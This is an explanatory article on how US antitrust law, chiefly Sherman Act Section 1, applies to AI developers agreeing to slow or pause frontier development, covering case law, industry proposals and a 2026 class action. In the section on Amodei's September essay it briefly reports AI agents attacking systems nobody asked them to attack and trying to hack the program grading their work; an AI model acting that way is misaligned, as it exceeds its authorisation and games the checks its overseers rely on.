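# Antitrust law and coordinated slowing among AI developers

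## What does antitrust law forbid competitors to do together?

Antitrust law is meant to keep companies competing with one another. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, the oldest federal antitrust statute, forbids agreements in restraint of trade. This rule now matters for artificial intelligence because some frontier developers, the companies that train some of the most capable AI models, have said they would slow down if their rivals did the same.

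Suppose two of them act on it. Each has a new model almost ready. Their executives meet, agree that neither model is safe enough yet, and promise each other to hold both back for six months. No statute or regulator requires the delay. This is a coordinated slowdown, in which competing developers delay training, development or release together. A pause is the strictest form.

### Why one developer may not stop alone

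If both companies think their models are unsafe, either could wait, but a company that waits alone may fall behind. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all worked at OpenAI at the time, describe this problem in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They assume at least a moderate reward for reaching the market first, such as customers who find it hard to switch later, or first claim on scarce data, hardware and researchers. A company can then get ahead by cutting its safety work, which gives its rivals reason to cut theirs. This is a collective action problem, because all the companies would be better off if they all cooperated, but each expects to do better by not cooperating.

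Their model of the choice is short. Let *p* be the probability, in one developer's estimate, that its rival will wait. The developer values four outcomes: *a* if both wait, *b* if it waits and the rival releases, *c* if it releases and the rival waits, and *d* if both release. Waiting is rational when

*p·a* + (1 − *p*)*·b* > *p·c* + (1 − *p*)*·d*

If, for example, *a* = 3, *b* = 0, *c* = 4 and *d* = 1, waiting is worth 3*p* and releasing is worth 3*p* + 1, so releasing is better by one point however much the developer trusts its rival. Both developers therefore release and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by waiting. A contract that imposes a penalty worth 2 points on anyone who releases early lowers the value of releasing to 3*p* − 1, which makes waiting the better choice for each of them. Askell and colleagues discuss other ways to change the numbers, including liability, regulation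 and greater trust. They also concede that being first may matter less in AI than they assume, in which case developers have less incentive to race.

A contract that penalizes early release works the way a cartel does. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents of Univ. of Okla.*, a 1984 Supreme Court case, the NCAA, which governs much of American college sport, had capped the number of football games its member colleges could televise and threatened to discipline colleges that sold games outside its plan. The trial court called this a "classic cartel", citing the limits on production and the means of punishing members who broke them. The two developers' contract would have both features.

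Antitrust law deliberately leaves some collective action problems unsolved. In a price war, every seller would earn more if they all kept prices high, but buyers benefit because the sellers cannot coordinate. Askell and colleagues group the safety race with pollution instead, because the harm falls partly on people who neither make nor buy the product. They add that companies can cooperate on safety spending while still competing in research. That distinction applies better to a shared minimum standard for testing than to a six-month hold on release, which suspends part of the competition.

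### The two elements of a Section 1 case

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that police competition, summarizes Section 1 as outlawing "every contract, combination, or conspiracy in restraint of trade". The Supreme Court decided long ago that the act bans only unreasonable restraints, although read literally it would cover even two people forming a partnership. A plaintiff therefore has to show that there was an agreement and that it restrains trade unreasonably.

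An agreement need not be a signed document. The Justice Department's resource manual for prosecutors refers to an "agreement, understanding or meeting of the minds" between at least two competitors. The passage, quoted in Nicholas Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), adds that in a criminal case the agreement itself is the offense, and prosecutors need not prove that anyone carried it out. If their promise is of the forbidden kind, the two developers break the law on the day they make it, even if one of them backs out and releases a month later.

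Whether a restraint is unreasonable depends partly on who agreed with whom. Lawyers call an agreement between competitors horizontal, and an agreement between firms at different levels of distribution, such as a manufacturer and a shop, vertical. Courts are far more suspicious of horizontal agreements, and a deal between two frontier developers to delay competing models is plainly horizontal.

### How closely a court looks

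Under the per se rule, some agreements between competitors are illegal regardless of their effects or the reasons for them. The FTC's examples are plain arrangements to fix prices, divide markets or rig bids, for which it says "no defense or justification is allowed". If courts applied the rule to a pause in AI development, the developers could not defend themselves with evidence that their models were dangerous.

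A pause looks most like an output restriction, which is an agreement between competitors to make, develop or sell less than they otherwise would. A pause is not one of the FTC's three examples, but in the NCAA case the Supreme Court grouped output limits with price fixing as practices that courts "ordinarily" condemn per se because they are so likely to harm competition. The Court did not apply the per se rule to the NCAA, however, because college football cannot exist unless rival colleges agree on such things as the size of the field and the number of players, and a college that adopted the NCAA's amateur rules alone might soon be unable to compete. It considered the NCAA's justifications, but still struck down the television plan. A developer that pauses alone may also struggle to compete, but an AI model, unlike a football match, can exist without a rival's cooperation.

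Most antitrust cases fall under the rule of reason, the test under which a court weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. The burden of proof moves back and forth, in three steps that the Supreme Court's *Ohio v. American Express Co* (2018) lays out:

1. The plaintiff must prove a substantial anticompetitive effect that harms consumers in the relevant market. Direct evidence would be lower output, higher prices or worse quality. Indirect evidence would be market power, plus some sign that the restraint harms competition.
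2. The defendant must then show a procompetitive rationale for the restraint.
3. If the defendant does so, the plaintiff can still win by showing that less anticompetitive means could reasonably achieve the same benefits.

The American Express case ended at step one. The company's contracts barred merchants from encouraging customers to use other cards, and the government and several states argued that this had raised merchants' fees. The Court looked for evidence about card transactions as a whole and found none that their number had fallen or that their price exceeded a competitive level. The volume of transactions grew by 30% between 2008 and 2013.

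Plaintiffs challenging the six-month delay would have an easier start, because the developers' agreement would have kept two usable models off the market. They might also avoid a long dispute over how to define the market. The Supreme Court noted in American Express that it had condemned some agreements between competitors without defining the market precisely, and that vertical restraints are different. The developers would then have to give a *procompetitive* reason for the delay, which would be hard because their actual reason is danger. At step three, the plaintiffs could reply that each company was free to test for longer on its own, or that the two could have compared test results without setting a common release date.

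The "quick look" is a shorter review that falls between the per se rule and the full rule of reason. It suits arrangements whose harm would be apparent to "an observer with even a rudimentary understanding of economics", as the Supreme Court put it in a 1999 case about dentists' advertising. The plaintiff has much less to prove at step one, and the defendant has to begin by justifying the arrangement. The boundaries between these tests are not sharp. In the NCAA case, the Court acknowledged that there is often "no bright line" between per se and rule of reason analysis, because judges may need to learn a lot about a market before they can presume anything about it.

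### Who can bring a case

The Justice Department can bring civil suits, and only it can bring criminal charges. The maximum criminal fine for a corporation is $100 million, twice the gain from the crime, or twice the victims' loss, whichever is largest. An individual faces up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million, or more under the same formula. According to the department's *Antitrust Statutes*, a chapter of its manual for federal prosecutors, it generally reserves prosecution under Section 1 for per se offenses between competitors. The chapter gives price fixing, bid rigging and market allocation as examples. It does not mention output restrictions, but the list is only illustrative. Prosecuting an openly announced pause with a stated safety purpose would be unusual, but the chapter does not rule it out.

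The FTC enforces a separate statute that bans "unfair methods of competition". That statute covers every violation of the Sherman Act and some other conduct. The commission can order a company to stop, and it can seek an injunction in federal court. If it finds evidence of a crime, it has to refer the matter to the Justice Department.

State attorneys general can enforce their own states' antitrust statutes, many of which follow the federal model, and can also bring cases under federal antitrust law. They may seek court orders to protect a state's economy and may recover damages on behalf of residents injured by a Sherman Act violation (National Association of Attorneys General [NAAG], 2021).

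Private plaintiffs bring most antitrust suits. A business or individual that proves a loss can recover treble damages, so a customer with a proven loss of $10 million would collect $30 million. The harm from a model that arrived six months late would be hard to quantify. But a private plaintiff can also ask for an injunction against the agreement, which may be the more serious threat to a pause because it would end the pause while it still mattered.

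Because so many parties can sue, assurances from federal agencies offer only limited protection. A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. Even a favorable letter leaves Section 1 unchanged, so a state attorney general or a customer could still sue. Felstead makes the same point about agency guidance in general, and adds that enforcement priorities can change with an administration. Agencies can also withdraw guidance, as the Justice Department and the FTC did in December 2024 with their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Congress could prevent federal, state and private suits by passing a statute that exempts specified conduct from antitrust liability, provided the exemption also covered state law.

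### Slowing alone, sharing safety information, agreeing to delay

The legal risk of "coordination" among AI developers varies a great deal with what the companies do, though people in the industry often speak of it as one thing.

A developer that decides by itself to hold back a model has made no agreement, so Section 1 does not apply, even if customers are harmed. Felstead sees little antitrust concern in such a pause, even when the developer acts under public pressure. Rivals may notice and choose to wait as well. Lawyers call this conscious parallelism, meaning that competitors act alike because they watch one another, and courts do not treat it alone as an agreement. The legal risk begins when a company waits because of an assurance from a rival, and the hardest question in a case is often what counts as proof of that assurance.

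Sharing safety information usually involves an agreement, but one very different from an agreement to sell less. Companies might test one another's models for dangerous behavior, report accidents and near misses, or compare methods of keeping models under control. Felstead thinks it possible, and perhaps likely, that most such work would survive the rule of reason. The danger is that companies may also reveal commercial information. Projected release dates or pricing plans can help competitors coordinate without promising each other anything, and access to an unreleased model may let a rival infer commercial plans that nobody meant to disclose. Companies may also avoid lawful sharing because they fear an investigation or a lawsuit, a problem lawyers call a chilling effect.

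Agreeing to delay carries the most legal risk. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, writes that a coordinated pause could be the most useful safety measure available, but that a court could readily treat it as an output restriction. Felstead gives this warning despite favoring legal reform to allow such cooperation.

The antitrust risk of a delay depends largely on its form. Felstead's longer paper examines a scheme from the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers stop work when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities. If the developers sign a contract with one another, Felstead sees a considerable risk of per se treatment. In another version, each developer signs separately with the same outside auditor and promises to stop when the auditor reports that anyone's model has failed. The developers then have no contract with one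 another, but one company's failed test still holds back another company's product. Felstead thinks an independent auditor and objective tests might give the developers a respectable argument for the rule of reason, but would not guarantee it. Developers who pause because a statute or regulation requires it do not violate antitrust law.

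## What have AI developers proposed to do together?

Researchers proposed the pause scheme that Felstead examined. Developers have made their own offers since 2018, ranging from talking about safety to limiting how capable a model may become.

### Early promises and a request for guidance

In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before it did, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", a definition quoted in The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018). A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. OpenAI would settle the details in case-by-case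 agreements with the other project.

The promise bound only OpenAI, and the other project would not have had to slow down. Keeping the promise would still have required an agreement that one competitor would stop developing a rival product. OpenAI left the promise out of the principles it published in April 2026, according to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*.

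In June 2023, Anthropic responded to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency that had asked for views on how to hold AI companies accountable. Anthropic's *AI Accountability Policy Comment* (2023) urged regulators to "issue guidance on permissible AI industry safety coordination given current antitrust laws". The company repeated the request a week later in a public post, *Charting a path to AI accountability*.

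Anthropic asked only what existing law allowed. It did not ask for an exemption or for permission to slow down jointly with other developers. In the same comment, it relied on regulation to hold back dangerous models. Under its proposal, a developer whose model crossed a set risk threshold without sufficient safeguards would have to halt deployment and notify regulators.

In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information to detect attempts to copy their models by harvesting the models' outputs. They shared it through the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit they had formed with Microsoft in 2023. The companies were still unsure how much they could lawfully share, even for this defensive work, according to the International Center for Law & Economics, which cites the Bloomberg report in its comments to regulators. In May, the Competitive Enterprise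 Institute (2026), a free-market research group, asked the Justice Department and the FTC for guidance on AI safety cooperation, quoting Anthropic's 2023 request.

Calls for a pause came mostly from outside the companies. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, asked all developers in an open letter to pause training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed the letter, but no developer paused.

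### Anthropic's conditional offer

By June 2026 Anthropic had said publicly that it would probably stop if the other leading developers did. It made the offer in an essay from its Anthropic Institute on recursive self-improvement, the prospect of an AI system that can design and develop its own successor without human help. Anthropic wrote that AI had not reached that point but was already speeding up AI development.

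Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, quotes Anthropic's main terms. The company wrote that it expected to "slow down or temporarily pause" if its leading rivals verifiably did the same, which falls short of a commitment. Anthropic said it would not go first because a pause by one company would change which company led without creating the wider deliberation it thinks is missing. It added that everyone might be less safe if the least cautious developers caught up in the meantime.

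If Anthropic meant its offer, it must value waiting together more than releasing alone. In the earlier numerical example of Askell and colleagues' model, releasing was always the better choice, so even perfect verification would not have persuaded a developer to wait. Suppose instead that a developer values waiting together at 4, releasing alone at 3, releasing together at 1 and waiting alone at 0. If it thinks its rival will wait with probability *p*, waiting is worth 4*p* and releasing is worth 2*p* + 1, so it should wait whenever *p* is above one half. Such a developer needs good evidence about its rivals more than it needs a contract with penalties. But evidence that includes an assurance from a rival raises the antitrust problem again.

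Anthropic said a credible pause would require several well-resourced developers, in more than one country, to agree to stop under the same conditions. Each would have to verify that the others had stopped, and they would have to settle "what triggers [the pause], what lifts it, and who adjudicates". Anthropic acknowledged that no institution yet has both the authority and the technical capacity to decide when a model is too dangerous to build or release. It planned to talk with policymakers, researchers, civil society groups and other AI companies over the following months about better options for coordination.

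The heads of the three best-known developers already disagreed about who should adjudicate, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power from the start to block a model's release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind preferred a standards body funded by the industry and overseen by the federal government, like the one that supervises American stockbrokers. Its reviews would be voluntary at first and might later become a condition of selling in the market. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed an international forum led by the United States and modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would certify countries and companies, and those that failed to comply could lose access to frontier models and markets.

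On July 28 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They argued that developers might be close to automating AI research, and that competitive pressure kept any company or country from slowing down alone. Their request was narrow, as the newsletter The AI Daily Brief notes. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The employees signed as individuals, so it is hard to read the letter as a promise by one company to another.

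### Amodei's September essay and the "narrow waiver"

On September 12, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) went further and called for slower progress. Amodei had thought the 2023 pause proposal made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He gave two reasons for supporting a slowdown now. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had also recently attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and had tried to hack the program that graded their work. Amodei thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time for safety research.

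He was careful to say that "pacing" does not mean halting training. The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, ongoing access like that of an employee. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for anyone else, and called on governments to require it of other developers.
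2. Frontier developers in democratic countries coordinate on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The antitrust difficulty is in the second step. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support". Huamani (2026), in the Associated Press report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, quotes him describing that support. He said it would help if the government mediated the discussions between companies "or at least" enabled them. The government would not have to take part, but it would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

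The waiver Amodei describes, an exemption from antitrust law, covers only conversations. But the second step also includes limits on the rate of progress, which companies would have to agree on and then keep. A waiver for talks might not protect the resulting agreement. It is also unclear who would issue the waiver, though only Congress could give the companies full protection.

Amodei also wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage. But it would also mean that the companies stop competing on speed. In a critical response, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public. Whatever Amodei's motives, a limit on everyone's rate of progress could help preserve such a lead.

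### The replies

Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, responded publicly on the same day. Huamani describes them as agreeing with Amodei's proposals, but attributes no specific terms to Musk or Hassabis. According to *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026), Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had taken the opposite side two days before the essay appeared.

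A company that agrees with an essay of this kind could mean that it would accept outside evaluators without coordinating with anyone, support a statute that bound all developers equally, or agree to limit its own rate of progress if the others limited theirs. Only the last of these is a coordinated slowdown.

Two days later, Altman welcomed a "federal framework that sets consistent safety requirements", but added that OpenAI did not believe "we need to wait for an anti-trust exemption or legislation" before beginning "the work of providing this confidence". Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, contrasts this with Amodei's request for a waiver. The two positions do not necessarily conflict. Amodei's request concerned discussions between companies, while a developer can give the public more confidence without an exemption by testing its own models for longer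 or inviting evaluators in. Altman's statement leaves unclear whether OpenAI also meant to begin discussions with other companies.

The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, which means the cooperation began before Amodei's essay. The legal significance of this work depends on what the companies discussed. On September 18 four subscribers to the companies' AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the public exchange was itself an illegal agreement to slow down.

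### From an industry agreement to legislation

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) relies much more on government. Amodei published it on November 30, when Democrats were about to take control of both houses of Congress (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). President Trump had by then rejected the September calls for regulation.

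The essay outlines a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. The government would be able to block risky training. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If a statute imposed that wait, developers would not need to promise each other that they would wait.

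Amodei also changed how he described his earlier plan. In September, he called on companies to coordinate as the plan's second step, with government support where the law made that difficult. In November, he summarized that step as democratic governments and industry working together to govern the pace of AI. He did not attribute the change to the lawsuit, but the new wording sounds less like an agreement among competitors.

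Amodei rejected a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. His position is hard to reconcile with the Anthropic Institute's offer in June. The Institute had tried to meet that objection by requiring developers in several countries to stop together, but Amodei evidently doubts that they would do so.

Meanwhile, Anthropic had started following parts of the plan on its own. Amodei wrote that outside evaluators had begun work at the company, and his essay disclosed a delay in training, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports much of the proposed legislation but considers Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate" and objects that the company is still racing toward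 superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

### OpenAI's capability limits

On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman made a different proposal, in which developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and revise them over time. Passing each limit would require showing that safeguards are adequate. The Next Web reported the plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). Altman and Brockman also said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

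They suggested defining the limit by perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and one that always gave it one in five would have a perplexity of 5. Lower scores mean better prediction, so a ceiling on capability would be a minimum perplexity.

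Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit based on it would also push developers toward more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. This training can make a model much more useful without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a developer could stay within the limit while its models became more capable.

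The two companies were now discussing how to measure a limit as well as whether to have one. A regulator could use a shared measure to set a limit, and the developers could use it just as easily in a private agreement. But the developers would then be agreeing on how good their competing products may become.

| Date | Proposal | What developers would coordinate | Who would check | Government's part |
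|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | OpenAI's charter | OpenAI stops competing with a project close to AGI and assists it | Left to case-by-case agreements | None in the promise itself |
| June 2023 | Anthropic's request for guidance | Safety work, of kinds for regulators to specify | Not part of the request | Regulators explain what current law permits |
| By June 2026 | Anthropic Institute essay | Slower development or a temporary pause | Developers verify one another; adjudicator undecided | Policymakers join talks on how to coordinate |
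| July 28, 2026 | Employees' open letter | Tools for pacing, with no slowdown yet | The tools would have to make this possible | The US supports an international effort |
| September 12, 2026 | Amodei's first essay | Safety standards and limits on the rate of progress | Embedded outside evaluators | Mediates, or grants a waiver for safety conversations |
| September 14, 2026 | Altman's statement | Work to provide confidence in safety, possibly by each company alone | Not specified in the statement | A federal framework is welcome, but work can start without it |
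| November 30, 2026 | Amodei's second essay | Testing and waiting periods, under a common law | Auditors and embedded evaluators | Sets the rules and can block risky training |
| November 30, 2026 | Altman and Brockman's proposal | Limits on capability, perhaps measured by perplexity | Developers must show adequate safeguards to pass a limit | The limits would rest on agreement among developers |

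## When do public statements about slowing down amount to an agreement?

The developers made most of these proposals in public, so a plaintiff can gather much of the evidence from company websites and social media. But a public call for slower progress is not yet an agreement. In *Monsanto v. Spray-Rite* (1984), a dispute over herbicide distribution, the Supreme Court said a plaintiff must prove "a conscious commitment to a common scheme". Executives can make such a commitment without signing anything, though companies that behave identically for years may not have made one.

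### How courts infer an agreement

The simplest proof of an agreement is direct evidence, such as a recording of the conversation, an email that sets out the terms, or testimony from someone who took part. Companies that knowingly break the law try not to leave such evidence, so most plaintiffs have to rely on circumstantial evidence. They usually begin by showing that rivals did the same thing at about the same time.

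Parallel behavior is not enough on its own to prove an agreement. In *Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount* (1954), a suburban cinema in Baltimore asked the major film distributors for new releases, and all of them refused, keeping the films for downtown cinemas. The distributors explained that a downtown cinema would earn them more, which gave each of them a good reason to refuse whatever the others did. The jury found for the distributors, and the Supreme Court let the verdict stand, noting that it had never treated parallel behavior as conclusive proof of agreement. In *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson* (1993), a case about cigarette prices, the Court described how a few large sellers may keep prices high simply because each expects the others to do so. The Court called this conscious parallelism and said it was "not in itself unlawful".

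The leading case on the other side, *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), also came from the film business. The manager of two affiliated cinema chains in Texas wrote to eight distributors, naming all eight in each letter. He demanded that they require cheaper cinemas to charge at least 25 cents for top films after their first run and to stop showing those films in double bills. The distributors largely complied. The Court inferred an agreement without direct evidence that they had discussed the demand with one another. Each distributor knew that the others had received the same demand, each risked losing business if it complied alone, and the new terms broke sharply with past practice. The Court held that it was enough that they had joined in "knowing that concerted action was contemplated and invited".

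*Interstate Circuit* is an awkward precedent for AI developers because a published essay calling on the whole industry to coordinate also lets every rival know that the others have received the same invitation. But the distributors in that case did more than approve of the letter they had all received. They changed their film rental terms, and the Court relied on that conduct.

Lawyers use the term "plus factors" for the additional facts that turn parallel conduct into evidence of agreement. The most persuasive is usually conduct that would hurt a company unless its rivals did the same. Unexplained changes of practice and private communications also count. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, applies these factors strictly. In *In re Musical Instruments* (2015), guitar makers adopted similar policies on advertised prices while attending the same trade meetings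 and facing pressure from the same large retailer, Guitar Center. The court upheld the dismissal because each manufacturer had its own reason to please an important customer, and going to trade meetings did not suggest an illegal agreement.

How much evidence a plaintiff needs also depends on how far the case has gone. At the start, the complaint only has to contain facts that make an agreement plausible. The Supreme Court set that standard in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), in which telephone subscribers alleged that regional phone companies had agreed to stay out of one another's territories. The subscribers pointed out that the companies had not entered one another's markets, and quoted one chief executive as saying that doing so might turn a quick dollar "but that doesn't make it right". The Court thought the more natural explanation was that each former monopolist was content to stay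 in its own territory and expected its neighbors to do the same. It also held that a judge could read the full newspaper article the quotation came from, in which the executive had given an economic reason for staying out.

Plaintiffs who survive this stage can demand internal documents and question executives under oath. They then face a stricter test before trial. Under *Matsushita v. Zenith* (1986), they need evidence that tends to exclude the possibility that the companies acted independently.

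### Agreements through an intermediary

Competitors can also reach an agreement without speaking to one another. In *Toys "R" Us v. FTC* (2000), the retailer wanted toy manufacturers to stop selling certain toys to warehouse clubs, which undercut its prices. Each manufacturer hesitated because rivals that kept supplying the clubs would gain at its expense. Toys "R" Us relayed assurances among them until each restricted its sales on the understanding that its rivals would too. A federal appeals court upheld the FTC's finding that the manufacturers had agreed with one another as well as with the retailer.

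Lawyers compare this arrangement to a wheel. The intermediary is the hub, its separate deals are the spokes, and the understanding among the competitors is the rim. Without the rim, there are only vertical deals, which courts treat more leniently.

Outside evaluators who work inside several AI companies could become a hub of this kind. An evaluator that publishes what it finds at each company gives the developers no more information about one another than it gives the public. But an evaluator would be acting as a hub if it told Google that OpenAI would hold back its next model provided that Google did the same, and Google then held its model back. Toys "R" Us played the same role among the manufacturers. Amodei's plan for embedded evaluators does not call for them to carry such messages, and developers who adopt the plan would be wise to forbid it in writing.

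### Invitations that nobody accepts

If a rival refuses an invitation to collude, there is no agreement and Section 1 of the Sherman Act does not apply. In 1982 the head of American Airlines called the head of Braniff, a rival airline, and proposed that both raise fares by 20%. Braniff's chief recorded the call and did not take up the offer. The Justice Department had to sue for attempted monopolization under Section 2 instead, which it could do because the two airlines together carried most of the passengers at Dallas–Fort Worth airport.

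The FTC does not need to prove an agreement, since it treats an invitation to collude as an unfair method of competition even when nobody responds. The invitation can be public. Valassis, one of only two American publishers of the coupon booklets that came with Sunday newspapers, was in a price war with its rival, News America. On a conference call with investors in July 2004, its executives said Valassis would stop bidding low for News America's customers, watch how News America responded, and return to low prices if it did not reciprocate. The FTC alleged that investors had no need for so much detail and that the real audience was News America. Valassis settled in 2006 and accepted an order barring such invitations.

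Almost all of the FTC's invitation cases have ended in settlements like this one, so courts have hardly tested the theory. The consequences are also milder than in a Section 1 case. The commission's order normally forbids the company from repeating the conduct, and private plaintiffs cannot sue under the FTC's statute.

### From a pause announced alone to private talks

A developer that announces a three-month delay to a model because its own tests found a danger faces very little legal risk, provided it has not agreed on the delay with other developers or invited them to join it. The risk rises a little if the developer has previously explained why stopping would put it at too great a disadvantage. In February 2026 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of public but non-binding safety commitments. According to the law firm Cravath (2026), Anthropic would no longer commit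 to delaying certain potentially dangerous research on its own if it believed that it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. If Anthropic later paused while its rivals were close behind, a plaintiff could ask what had changed and suggest that the rivals had given Anthropic an assurance.

A developer that pauses after seeing a rival pause is engaged in conscious parallelism. Whether a court suspects an agreement will depend largely on whether pausing was in the follower's interest without one. The two numerical examples of Askell and colleagues' model differ on this point, assuming the follower can see that its rival has really stopped. In the example of an ordinary race, the follower would get 4 by releasing and 3 by waiting, so waiting is a sacrifice that a plaintiff could attribute to a secret understanding. In the example based on Anthropic's offer, it would get 3 by releasing and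 4 by waiting, so it would prefer to wait even without a promise.

Evidence of danger can therefore help a developer in these cases even if a court would not accept it as a justification for an agreement. A developer that delayed because its own test results alarmed it, or because its lawyers feared liability for an accident, had a reason that did not depend on a promise from its rivals. Dated test results and minutes of the decision would help prove that reason. Its case would be weaker if the minutes recorded only that it expected a competitor to wait until March.

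A published promise to pause if others verifiably do the same is harder to classify. Until somebody accepts, it can only be an invitation, and there are good reasons to publish one. Anthropic made its conditional offer in June 2026, days after filing confidentially to go public, according to Bloomberg Law's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). Investors would want to know that the company might stop developing its main product, and governments would want to know what it thought a pause required. The offer also lacked the detail that got Valassis into trouble. Anthropic said it expected to slow down, but it did not name a date, model or rival, or say what would start or end a pause.

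A more exact pledge to slow down is more useful for safety because rivals can tell what would satisfy it, but the same precision makes it a better invitation to collude. Verification raises the same problem, since a cartel also needs to know whether its members are cheating.

A pledge to slow down can create antitrust risk even if it is made publicly. In *In re Petroleum Products* (1990), oil companies had publicly announced when they were withdrawing discounts from their dealers. The Ninth Circuit held that a jury could treat the announcements as evidence of an agreement, because they seemed to serve little purpose except to help the companies coordinate. A later case about airlines had a different result. In October 2008, AirTran's chief executive told investors that the airline was ready to charge for a first checked bag but had not done so, mainly because Delta, its largest competitor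 in Atlanta, did not. He said AirTran would rather follow than lead. Within three weeks, both airlines had announced a fee. Passengers sued, and a judge refused to dismiss the case, but the airlines won in 2017 after the court saw their internal records. Delta had its own reasons for adopting a fee and had just merged with Northwest, which already charged one. An appeals court affirmed the decision the next year.

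The other case is closer to a slowdown in AI because it concerned output. Passengers alleged that four large US airlines had used public talk of "capacity discipline" to hold down the number of seats they offered. The judge refused to dismiss the case in 2016, and in 2023 refused to rule for Delta and United before trial. The other two airlines had already settled for $60 million in total. To get this far, the passengers relied on both the public statements and years of data on how many seats the airlines had actually offered.

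The second developer to publish a conditional pledge would take a larger antitrust risk than the first. If two rivals each declare that they will stop when the other does, they have come close to the understanding that the toy manufacturers reached through Toys "R" Us. They might argue that neither had promised to stop first. That argument would be weak if they also used the same trigger, such as a particular score on a particular test, and both stopped when a model reached it.

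Private talks about timing carry the most risk because they can supply direct evidence. One executive's note that a competitor "will hold until the spring if we do" could be enough to prove an agreement. Even without an explicit promise, a private discussion of release dates followed by matching delays would give a plaintiff evidence that the developers had a chance to agree and then acted as if they had. Developers may have lawful reasons to meet, and a meeting by itself is weak evidence of an agreement, as the guitar makers' case confirms. But people who meet to discuss how long a safety test takes can easily move on to when the model will come out. An executive who hears a competitor mention release timing is safer objecting and leaving than staying silent. If the executive stays silent and the company later delays its own model, the company will find it hard to show that the remark had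 no effect.

### The complaint in *Buist v. Anthropic*

A court may soon have to apply these rules to AI developers. On September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California (*Buist v. Anthropic, PBC*, No. 3:26-cv-10693). Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the plaintiffs as AI users in Florida and California. They want to represent a nationwide class of paid subscribers to Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini.

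*Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the complaint. In a single claim under Section 1, the plaintiffs allege that the four companies agreed to limit how fast their competing products improve, and that this restrains both output and quality. They want treble damages and an injunction.

The plaintiffs object to a private agreement that would "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". Huamani reports that they do not object to a company slowing down by itself, and that they accept that developers may ask Congress or the White House for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if powerful companies controlled its safety through private agreements. Stan notes that the complaint does not accuse the companies of inventing their safety concerns.

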